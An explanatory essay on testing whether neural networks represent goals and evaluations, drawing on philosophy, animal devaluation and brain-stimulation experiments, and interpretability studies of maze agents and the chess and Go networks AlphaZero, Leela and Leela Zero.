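In his talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what it takes for a state to evaluate something. He requires consciousness because he is interested in experiences that feel good or bad, but his other conditions concern only what the state does. On the input side, the state should track how good or bad a thing is. On the output side, it should motivate an action that implies an evaluation of that thing, to a degree that depends on some parameter of the state. This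 means continuing or stopping an action, pursuing or avoiding a situation, or approaching or withdrawing from an object.

Butlin contrasts this with someone whose past conditioning makes them turn left on reaching a junction. The junction causes the turn, but turning left doesn't treat the junction as good or bad. This excludes the trace "left" in the gridworld, which triggers a movement without evaluating anything. Butlin also tentatively suggests that evaluative states feed into further cognition and do not cause actions directly. He therefore regards the outputs of a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, as more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation. The value network in AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, does feed into further processing, since its evaluations of possible future positions change the probability of the moves that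 lead to them.

A stored choice of target comes closer to meeting these conditions than a stored movement does. Suppose the agent first settles on "apple", keeps that word in memory and then plans a route. Overwriting the word with "pear" would send the agent to the pear wherever it lay, by a detour if necessary. The stored word motivates approach and feeds into further planning, but it doesn't encode how much the agent values the target. When the door is shut, an agent whose target is "pear" still takes the ten-step detour, while an agent that values the pear at 0.82 goes to the apple. The stored target is still a goal because it sets the outcome that the agent's actions bring about, as a list without prices can for Anscombe's shopper.

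### The dispute over channel 55

A forum discussion of a network that finds cheese in mazes raised the difference between a belief and a goal. Alex Turner's post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) reported that changing a single activation in channel 55, one of the network's internal maps of the maze, could draw the agent to a chosen location. The post described such channels as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese.

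A commenter, CatGoddess, asked why channel 55 should count as motivation when it might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. CatGoddess considered this at least as likely, since moving the cheese should change the agent's model of its location. Peli Grietzer, who worked on the project with Turner, replied that several channels encode the cheese's location, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages pursuit under slightly different conditions. He regarded each channel as a perceptual gate to one of these computations.

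Turner added that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting its motivation. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some area of the maze. If there is cheese, that area follows it. Such a mechanism must consist of simple operations that are not motivational by themselves, so he thought it would be a mistake to look at one of them and ask where the real motivation is.

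CatGoddess agreed that motivation reduces to simple parts and that editing a belief can redirect the agent, but doubted that such edits would control agents at scale. CatGoddess argued that if an agent is smart and makes complicated plans, there is no reliable mapping from the state of its world model to a kind of behavior such as "put the red balls in the blue basket". Other parts of the agent might allow such control, and CatGoddess would call those parts its values. Turner agreed that belief edits would not scale and said he was mainly interested in how learned motivation is structured.

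By the tests in the table, CatGoddess is right about the channel, because the belief reading predicts that an edit can send the agent to a location without cheese. Turner's definition applies to the larger circuit that uses the channel, and that circuit can be goal-directed even if one of its inputs is a belief. The gridworld also illustrates the problem of scale, since an experimenter who sends the agent to the pear by storing a false position for the apple needs a new false position every time the pear moves. Raising the pear's worth has to be done only once, and it works wherever the pear is.

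Belief edits may also be hard to make in language models. A 2025 Anthropic fellowship project tested whether models genuinely believe facts that researchers had implanted in them. Further training on synthetic documents often produced genuine belief, but prompting and direct edits to the model's internals did not.

### Retargeting the search

The gridworld agent represents the value of an apple and of a pear, but not of every outcome an experimenter might want. No change to these two values would make it carry the apple to the pear. To do that, the agent would need to represent that outcome and have a planner that can work toward it.

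In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth builds a proposal for controlling AI systems on these two requirements. He assumes that an AI develops an internal concept of whatever its developers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can work toward many different targets. Developers would then find both inside the network and set the concept as the target of the search. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

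If it worked, this would also be strong evidence that the target is a goal, because the system would use its old skills to pursue a new outcome. Changing a forecast or a single action would not produce that behavior. In the gridworld, this would mean replacing "apple" with "pear" in the planner's target and seeing the agent find its way around the shut door.

Wentworth concedes that developers would still have to pick the right target, and he wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Developers would probably have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, even while its search was only partly formed.

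Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned in the comments whether AI systems will contain such a search process. Search takes a lot of computation, so training should favor heuristics, shortcuts that work well for particular problems. If a system compared only ten plans, as it might, its choice would depend largely on how it came up with those ten, and changing the criterion for comparing them would have little effect.

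Shah and Wentworth discussed A* search, a standard method for finding paths. It explores the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the remaining distance. Shah argued that these estimates are specific to a goal, so changing the goal requires changing the estimates. Wentworth replied that a program can generate them automatically by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, for example, the program can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the target, whatever the target is.

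Both situations are possible in the gridworld. If the planner uses straight-line distances, it can search for the pear as easily as for the apple. If it has memorized how far each square is from the apple, it will search in the wrong places after the experimenter changes its target. The agent may then fail to reach the pear even though its goal has changed. Another commenter imagined giving Stockfish, a strong chess program, the new goal of having as many pawns as possible. Its search would still run, but its heuristics for winning and its endgame tables would be of little use.

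A search can also call itself to solve smaller problems. If the door is locked, an agent looking for an apple may first search for a key. Replacing "key" with "pear" in that smaller search would disrupt this step, but the agent would still be after the apple once the smaller search ended. Wentworth therefore wants to retarget only the outermost search and let it set its own subproblems. An experimenter who finds a target inside a network needs to know whether it is the final goal or a means to it, because raising the worth of a key can also send an agent to the key by a new route. Unlocking the door in advance would help to tell the two apart, since an agent that wants the key only as a means would then have no reason to fetch it.

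### Belief and desire

Even with a clean option-specific result, behavior alone may not show whether a belief or a desire has changed. So far, the agent has used one chance of success for both fruits. Suppose it now keeps a separate chance for each and goes to the fruit with the higher product of chance and worth. Both chances are 90%, so the apple scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the pear 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. (Both are six steps away, so the cost of the steps makes no difference.)

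If the agent goes to the pear after an edit, the edit may have raised the pear's worth to 0.9, which gives the pear a score of 0.81, or lowered the apple's chance to 40%, which gives the apple a score of 0.32. In both cases, if the pear moves, the agent follows it. Raising the pear's chance alone could not have caused this, because even certainty would give the pear a score of only 0.5.

Choices alone can't separate an option's worth to the agent from the agent's estimate of its chance of getting it, because they depend only on the two multiplied together. Doubling the worth and halving the chance leaves the score unchanged. An apple with a chance of 45% and a worth of 1.6 scores 0.72, and so does one with a chance of 90% and a worth of 0.8. If the agent chooses a pear over the apple, the experimenter can try to find out why by placing both fruits right next to it, where it should have no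 doubt about reaching either. An agent that only doubted it could reach the apple would now take the apple, while one that values the pear more would still take the pear. But this test assumes that a fruit's worth doesn't depend on how hard it is to get. An agent that valued apples less when they were hard to reach could make all the same choices as one that doubted it could reach them.

An experimenter with access to the agent's internals can get another kind of evidence by seeing what changes each signal. Learning that the path to the apple is blocked should lower the agent's estimate of its chance of getting the apple, but not the value it places on the apple. Eating a large meal of apples should lower that value without changing the estimated chance. This difference is similar to the one between the detective's list and the shopper's in Anscombe's example.

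The contrast is less sharp if desires can be wrong in the way beliefs can. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that they can, because desires represent how good or bad the options are for the organism. The pear's worth in the gridworld may work the same way. If the pear really provides a reward of 0.5 and the agent keeps learning, an edited worth of 0.9 will fall back, just as the edited estimate did in Q-learning. The edited number would then be both a false forecast of reward and the evaluation that selected the destination.

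An agent trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal. Butlin points out that in a simple network without memory, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it changes the weights but plays no part in that processing. Training can therefore correct a representation of worth to fit the rewards even if the network doesn't represent reward as something to pursue.

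## How have animal experiments tested the same question?

The test of lowering an outcome's worth comes from psychology, where researchers use it to find out whether an animal acts to get the outcome or out of habit. Neuroscientists have since changed value signals directly by stimulating neurons while an animal chooses or learns.

### Outcome devaluation

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive while the lever is absent, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts presses without delivering any food.

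If the rat felt ill beside the lever, it might avoid the lever itself. If pressing still delivered food, the rat could learn from the next few pellets that pressing now has a bad result. Without either experience, the rat can press less only by combining what it learned separately about the lever and the food, that pressing brings this food and that the food is no longer worth having.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and the other delivered regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then paired one of the foods with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. In the final test, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill.

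A Q-learning agent would fail this test even though it chooses by value. Suppose it values pressing the lever at 0.8, and the food then loses all its value while the lever is absent. Because the agent can't press, its estimate doesn't change, and when the lever returns it presses as before until it receives the devalued food. An agent that separately stores "pressing brings a pellet" and "a pellet is worth 0.8" can adjust at once. A drop in pressing therefore shows that the food's current value governs the action. If pressing doesn't drop, psychologists call it a habit, but a stored value may still be driving it.

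A rat's lever pressing can depend on the food's current value early in training and stop depending on it later. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats with one session of training pressed less when they had just filled up on the food they were working for than when they were equally full from a different food. With more training, this difference quickly disappeared.

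An animal's failure to adjust its behavior is informative only if the food has lost its appeal. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* checked this by measuring how much the animals ate. After the lithium chloride treatment, mice ate significantly fewer pellets than untreated mice but pressed the lever just as often.

With two levers that deliver different foods, researchers can test whether devaluing one food specifically affects pressing on its lever. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports that rats selectively reduced their pressing on the lever for the devalued food. A rat that was merely tired or full would have pressed both levers less.

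### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

Devaluation can also show whether a brain signal follows an outcome's worth. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, contains neurons whose firing varies with the value of an offer. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys consume rewards until their choices showed that some rewards had lost more value than others. The neurons' responses changed in the same way, which would not have happened if they had encoded only what each reward was.

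In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether value signals affect choice by stimulating this region while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The neurons for the two juices are intermixed, so an electrode excites both groups. This could shift both values equally, which would leave the choice unchanged.

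Ballesta and colleagues got around the problem with a property called range adaptation. Each group of neurons spreads its firing rates over the range of values that its juice takes in a session. The same increase in firing therefore stands for a larger increase in value if the juice has a wider range. Suppose the current raises firing by 5% of its range. If the offers of juice A span 4 units of value and those of juice B span 8, A gains 0.2 and B gains 0.4, so the monkey should choose B more often. In general,

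change in ρ = (δr/Δr) · (ΔV_A − ΔV_B) / u_B

Here ρ is the number of drops of B that the monkey values as much as one drop of A. The fraction δr/Δr is the increase in firing as a share of the firing range, ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the value ranges of A and B, and u_B is the value of one drop of B. In the example, if a drop of B is worth 1, ρ falls by 0.2.

They tested this with a current of 50 microamperes in 97 sessions. The bias did tend to favor the juice with the wider range, but the correlation between the change in ρ and the difference in ranges was modest, at about 0.34. In another experiment, the offers appeared one after the other.

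| Offers | Current | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 50 μA during both | Toward the juice with the wider value range |
| In sequence | 25 μA during either | No significant bias toward the first or second offer |
| In sequence | 50 μA during one | Toward the other offer |
| In sequence | 100 μA or more during the first | Toward the second offer |
| In sequence | 100 μA or more during the second | Toward the first offer, with more variable choices |

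Ballesta and colleagues interpret the effects of high currents as a disruption of ongoing valuation. A referee objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* that high currents can also excite nerve fibers that only pass through the region. The high-current results are therefore weaker evidence about the orbitofrontal cortex itself.

Another referee suggested that, in the experiment with simultaneous offers, stimulated monkeys might just default to the juice they usually chose, which tended to be the one with the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues responded by analyzing 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen both juices about equally often, and found a higher correlation in those sessions, about 0.45. In 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, they also kept the same juices and electrode position and changed only the amounts on offer, and the bias usually shifted with the ranges.

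This experiment comes closest, among the stimulation experiments on animals, to changing the value of a single option. The juices switched sides unpredictably, so a movement bias can't explain the effect. But the current may have made the monkeys expect more juice rather than making each drop more attractive, and either change would raise the value of the offer.

The orbitofrontal cortex may not be necessary for choices between goods. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the middle part of the region in rats, and the rats' choices did not change. The researchers had previously found the same for the outer part. The inactivation was effective, because it disrupted another task. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of lesions and inactivation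 as conflicting and points to several other regions that represent value and influence choice. These regions might compensate for the loss of the orbitofrontal cortex, as backup components do in language models.

### Stimulating the striatum

The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps select actions. In *Transient stimulation of distinct subpopulations of striatal neurons*, Tai, Lee and colleagues (2012) trained mice to poke their noses into a central port and then choose a port on the left or right. One side gave water on 75% of correct choices, and the better side switched occasionally. On 6% of trials, they used light to activate one type of neuron in one half of the brain for half a second (a technique called optogenetics).

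Using light to activate neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor pushed choices toward the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain, while activating neurons that carry the D2 receptor pushed them toward the same side. Light had no such effect in control mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent protein but not the light-sensitive one.

The stimulation mattered most when the mice were undecided. Tai and colleagues modeled their choices as

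log odds of going left = β₀ + H + β_stim · X

where H sums up the effects of recent rewards, X is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on others, and β₀ is the animal's built-in preference for one side. If β_stim is 1, stimulation raises a 50% chance of going left to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. This pattern fitted the data, and Tai and colleagues concluded that the stimulation mimicked a fixed addition to the value of an action.

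A fixed push toward the left would fit the results just as well. In the equation, β_stim works exactly like β₀, which represents a side bias rather than a value. The timing is also consistent with both explanations. Two pulses of light before the go signal were enough to bias the choice, and delaying the light by 150 milliseconds made it much less effective, but a plan to move left would also have to form before the movement. Outside the task, half-second bursts did not make the mice turn, whereas a minute of D1 stimulation made them circle toward the side opposite the stimulation.

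Tai and colleagues expected no bias in a task with other movements, such as up and down, so it is safest to say that they altered a movement bias whose effect depended on the values of the options. Moving the preferred reward between the ports would have helped to distinguish this bias from a change in a reward's worth.

### Dopamine as a learning signal

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire when a reward is better than expected, much like a positive temporal-difference error. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this activity causes learning, using a procedure called blocking. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water. The researchers then added a light to the sound and gave the same reward. Normally rats learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward,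 so there is no prediction error to learn from.

Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error by stimulating dopamine neurons whenever the sugar water arrived. If the reward is worth 1 and the sound predicts 1, the error without stimulation is 0. If stimulation adds 0.5 to the error and each cue gains a fifth of it, the light's value rises by 0.1 on the first pairing. When the light later appeared alone, the stimulated rats spent more time at the reward port on the first trial than two control groups did. One group had received the same stimulation between trials, and the other had received the light pulses used for stimulation but lacked the gene needed to respond to them. Averaged over three trials, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

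To check whether the stimulation had worked by making the sugar water itself more valuable, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavors. The rats' preference did not change, which suggests that the stimulation altered a learning signal rather than the value of an option. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water. Stimulated rats kept responding to the cue, and they still reached the port faster than the controls the next day, without stimulation.

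It is less clear what the rats learned. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which cues paired with dopamine stimulation gained no value of their own but became associated with the events that followed. Keiflin and colleagues (2019) similarly found that stimulation promotes learning about which reward is coming. Steinberg's rats may have learned that the light predicted sugar water, not that the light itself was good. Devaluing the sugar water afterwards could distinguish the two, since rats would adjust immediately only if they had learned that the light predicted it.

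Dopamine neurons can carry a value signal without that signal driving learning. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020), the neurons' activity reflected predicted value before the outcome and prediction error after it. Changing the activity at the outcome affected what mice learned, but changing it at the earlier cue did not.

### False action-value neurons

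Much of the evidence that the striatum encodes action values comes from neural recordings. Researchers estimate each action's value (Q) from an animal's choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing correlates with exactly one of the estimates. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this method to neurons that could not have encoded those values. By chance, the method should have labeled just under 10% of them as action-value neurons.

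| Neurons | Labeled as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons with randomly drifting activity | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing an unrelated task | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anesthetized rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, compared with values from unrelated simulations | 43% |
| Simulated neurons encoding only the probability of a choice | 38% |

The method detected 42% of simulated neurons that encoded an action value, no more than the percentage it flagged among simulated neurons whose activity only drifted. Slow drift causes most of these false detections. An action value changes gradually as the animal learns, and a neuron's activity may also drift over a session, so the two often rise and fall together by coincidence. The statistical test treats every trial as independent evidence, but a session of 174 trials may contain only a few independent ups and downs,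 and longer sessions don't solve the problem.

The neurons in the last row came from a simulated learner that adjusted its choice probabilities directly, without computing action values. The probability of going left correlates positively with the estimated value of left and negatively with that of right. In noisy data, often only one of these correlations reaches significance, so the neuron looks as if it encodes the value of a single action.

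Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron with action values from other sessions as well as its own. In recordings from rat basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, this reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. To separate value from choice probability, they proposed mixing reward probabilities randomly across trials and testing each neuron against both the sum and the difference of the two probabilities. Only 5% of simulated choice-probability neurons passed both tests, compared with 32% of genuine action-value neurons.

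Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalyzing their own recordings in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. Using several methods that correct for drift, they still found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain area they tested except the dorsolateral striatum. They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict a test, because the better side switched after about 40 trials in every session of their experiments, making action values similar across sessions. Even with this test, they found significant signals in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

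Shin and colleagues found that many of these neurons also tracked the sum of the action values, which a pure choice-probability signal would not do. Their reply makes a good case that action-value signals exist, but correlations with firing can't show that the animals use those signals to choose.

### Applying these designs to networks

Drift can also make a probe's score misleading. During a chess game, the value estimate often moves steadily in one direction while the number of pieces falls, so a probe fitted to a few long games could track the piece count instead of the value estimate. The probe's score on value estimates from other games would be a better baseline than one that treats every position as independent.

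An experimenter can edit a network more precisely than an electrode can stimulate a brain, but several options may still share one direction in the activations. After editing the value of one option, the experimenter should read out every option's value to check that only one has changed. Swapping the options' positions, as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks, controls for the movement bias that may explain the choices of Tai's mice. Applying a random vector of the same size corresponds to shining light into the brain of a mouse without light-sensitive neurons, and applying the real vector at an irrelevant moment corresponds to Steinberg's stimulation between trials.

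Devaluation is harder to copy in a network because a rat learns that a food is bad by eating it, whereas a network with fixed weights and no memory can't learn anything between training and the test. The experimenter has to include the outcome's current value in the input, or retrain the network on the outcome in a setting where the original action isn't available. The test should then run with learning switched off, just as the rat's test runs without food.

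If the network now avoids the outcome, the experimenter can patch in the option's value signal from before the devaluation. If that signal drives the choice, the network should pursue the outcome again, even though its input or retrained weights still mark the outcome as worthless.

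## What do interventions on chess networks show?

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the first detailed study of a strong chess network, used probes to look for human chess concepts in a network that had learned only from games against itself. It did not edit the network, but later studies changed the activations of such networks and observed the moves they chose.

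### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They took some concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from the evaluation code of the chess program Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 more. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to each layer's 16,384 activations at many points in training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they fitted the same probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

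Probes could decode many concepts. Once training had passed 64,000 of its million steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe overrated White's position, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, whereas AlphaZero's network does. The quantity the probe decoded was therefore close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it.

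They also tried to predict the value output v from the concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here c lists the concept values for a position, w gives each concept a weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a knight 0.6. A player who is a knight up and two pawns down gets tanh(0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.2. When McGrath and colleagues used only differences in piece counts, the weights took about 128,000 training steps to approach the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000 steps on.

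Games between different versions of the network fit this order. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had not seen the numbers, concluded that the step-16,000 version lost to the step-32,000 version because it evaluated material poorly, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

The regression computes its concepts from the board, not from the network's activations, so it describes what the value output correlates with but not how the network produces it. McGrath and colleagues also explain that intervening on a single concept is difficult because one change to the board can alter several. For example, if a queen shields its king from check, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

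### From concepts to moves

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a vector v with as few large entries as possible that satisfies

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every depth. Here z⁺ stands for the activations in a position on the preferred line and z⁻ for those in a position on a rejected one. A direction that simply encodes value could also satisfy this condition, because the search prefers lines with higher values. The condition alone therefore doesn't separate the reason for a preference from the preference itself.

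Schut and colleagues then filtered the vectors. They trained an earlier version of the network on positions that exemplified each concept, and kept the concept only if this version learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they dropped 27.1% because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

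Four grandmasters, including Kramnik, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles of varying difficulty, and no control group practiced without the analysis, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the concepts.

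The same study includes an early steering experiment. For known strategic themes, such as vacating a square, Schut and colleagues replaced the activations z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

and counted how often the policy output's top move solved puzzles on that theme. Amplifying the concept could raise the score, and vectors that captured their theme more accurately raised it more. This suggests that the policy uses the concepts. But with their preferred β of 0.01, the added vector is never longer than 1% of z, while an α of 0.5 cuts z itself in half. A control that only shrank z would show how much the vector contributed. They also read only the policy output, so the experiment doesn't reveal whether AlphaZero's value estimate changed as well.

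### Patching future moves in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network works out future moves even without a tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares in every layer, so an experimenter can change what it stores about a single square.

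In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice.

The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles, filtered from 900,000 on Lichess. In each one, Leela gave every move by the solver a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave none of those moves more than 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. In 83% of the puzzles, that reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece there.

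They then made a corrupted version of each puzzle's board. They tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but barely lowered the small network's, then chose the one that affected the small network least. The chosen change should therefore affect the position's tactics without being obvious from simple patterns.

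Finally, they ran Leela on the original board but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the corrupted board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), and repeated the process for every square and layer.

In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most, since the two runs had hardly diverged elsewhere. In the last layers, the destination of the first move, g6 in the example, mattered most, because the policy head computes a move's score from its starting square and its destination. In between, the destination of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues picked the most influential square in each puzzle from the 61 that remained after excluding the altered square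 and the two destinations. Patching these squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

Information about the third move has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between positions, and each of Leela's heads has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In one layer 12 head, which Jenner and colleagues label L12H12, the weight connecting the third move's destination to the first move's was the largest in 29.8% of the puzzles. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

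Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information away from the third move's destination square. When they blocked the heads for the piece that would stand on that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

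A probe trained to find the third move's destination, given the destination of the first, was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play.

### Longer and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but did better than on a random network, so the seventh move may be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

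The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent had captured both pieces the solver had moved earlier, each on the square where it landed. It had almost no effect when it captured the piece the opponent had just moved. L12H12 also mattered mainly when the opponent's first reply landed on the same square as the solver's first move. When the reply landed elsewhere, no single head had a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues had also found weaker effects in such puzzles. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore strongest for sacrifices, which were unusually common because of how Jenner and colleagues selected their puzzles.

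Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Corrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led Leela to choose the other. This switch is better evidence of look-ahead than a drop in accuracy, because general damage to the network would probably not lead it to another good move.

### The dispute over learned search

On an online forum, a critic argued that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles. The critic had tested the network on another set of hard puzzles and found that its moves matched its value estimates poorly, which the critic took as evidence against calculation. The critic also argued that a network needs less stored knowledge once it has learned to search, so at some point in training Leela should have replaced many memorized patterns with a general algorithm, as small networks do on some toy tasks. The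 critic thought this had not happened.

Jenner replied that the critic's puzzles were probably too hard. Leela may often have found the first move because it looked natural, without seeing why it worked. If so, the small network should also give these moves a reasonable probability, and patching should have smaller effects than in the original puzzles. But Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. He saw no sharp boundary between a lookup table and an exhaustive search, and placed Leela far from both.

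The critic suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead algorithm should transfer to helpmates, where patterns from competitive play should be of little use. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so even fast learning might not settle the dispute.

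The patching results support Jenner's narrower claim that information about particular future moves affects Leela's choice in some positions, but they don't show that Leela compares many lines, as a search would. Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the right move could be read from an earlier layer, yet the policy head ranked another move higher.

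### What the two heads read in Leela Zero

Leela Zero, a separate program that plays Go, shows more clearly how policy and value can share activations. Its network represents the board with 256 channels, each a 19×19 map, and the policy and value heads take the same channels from the last shared layer as input. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, examined each head's weights to work out what it uses.

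Some channels already look like the final move probabilities, and the policy head does little more than pass them on. It calculates the score for passing mainly from the top edge of the board, but also slightly from the third row from the bottom. Du therefore predicted that a position with its best moves in that row would make Leela Zero more likely to pass. In an artificial position of this kind, Leela Zero was two to three times as likely to pass as in rotated and mirrored versions.

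The value head combines all 256 channels into a single map and reads it in two interlocking checkerboard patterns, one counting for the player and one against. An experimenter could probably shift the value estimate without changing the moves by altering these patterns in last-layer channels that the policy head largely ignores. This could happen even if an evaluation in an earlier layer had helped to choose those moves.

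Du also patched activations to study ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. The chase fails if a stone of the defender's color, called a ladder breaker, lies in its path. In 50 pairs of positions, Leela Zero gave the chasing move a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Copying channel 118 in the first five layers from the position with the breaker into the one without it produced 79.9% of this difference in log probability, equivalent to lowering the move's probability from 39.7% to about 6%.

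Some other channels did not affect the move, although their activity resembled a ladder being played out. Since the network had evaluated the ladder by the fifth layer, Du concluded that it probably uses simple heuristics rather than an internal search. Channel 118 responded in almost the same way when there was no ladder on the board. It seems to carry information about where stones lie, which the rest of the network uses to evaluate the ladder.

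### Means and evaluations

The information these experiments changed in Leela was also about facts in a line of play. In the example, the rook move to h4 matters because it is checkmate. A player who forgot that the rook could go there would no longer sacrifice the knight, but would still want to win. Similarly, disrupting Leela's representation of the rook move removes a means of winning, but does not show what makes a win better than a loss inside the network.

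Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and measured the value head's output. Patching the third move's destination also lowered the log odds of winning, and removing L12H12 lowered them by 0.49 on average. L14H3, an attention head in the last layer, mattered much more for the value output than for the policy output. Because the policy and value heads share a trunk, these results don't show that the lower value estimate caused the change of move.

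Jenner described a more informative test in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. In a few puzzles with two winning first moves, he and his colleagues intervened to disrupt one or both moves. Leela's value estimate fell only when they disrupted both, as it would if Leela evaluated a position by its best available line. They never ran this test systematically or published it. It complements Cruz's result, in which the policy switched to another line after the first was disrupted. But both experiments made a line unavailable rather than making an available line look better or worse.

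Jenner had also been unable to steer Leela to a move of his choice by adding a vector. He told Filan that subtracting a probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but that random changes to them could do similar damage.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would change Leela's internal evaluation of one candidate line while leaving its information about the moves intact. An experimenter could choose positions with two reasonable first moves, A and B, that go to different squares, and train a probe on the activations at each move's destination square to predict the search's evaluation of that move. If the probe works, the experimenter could edit the activations to raise its reading for A, check that its reading for B has not changed, and measure the effect on the policy and value heads.

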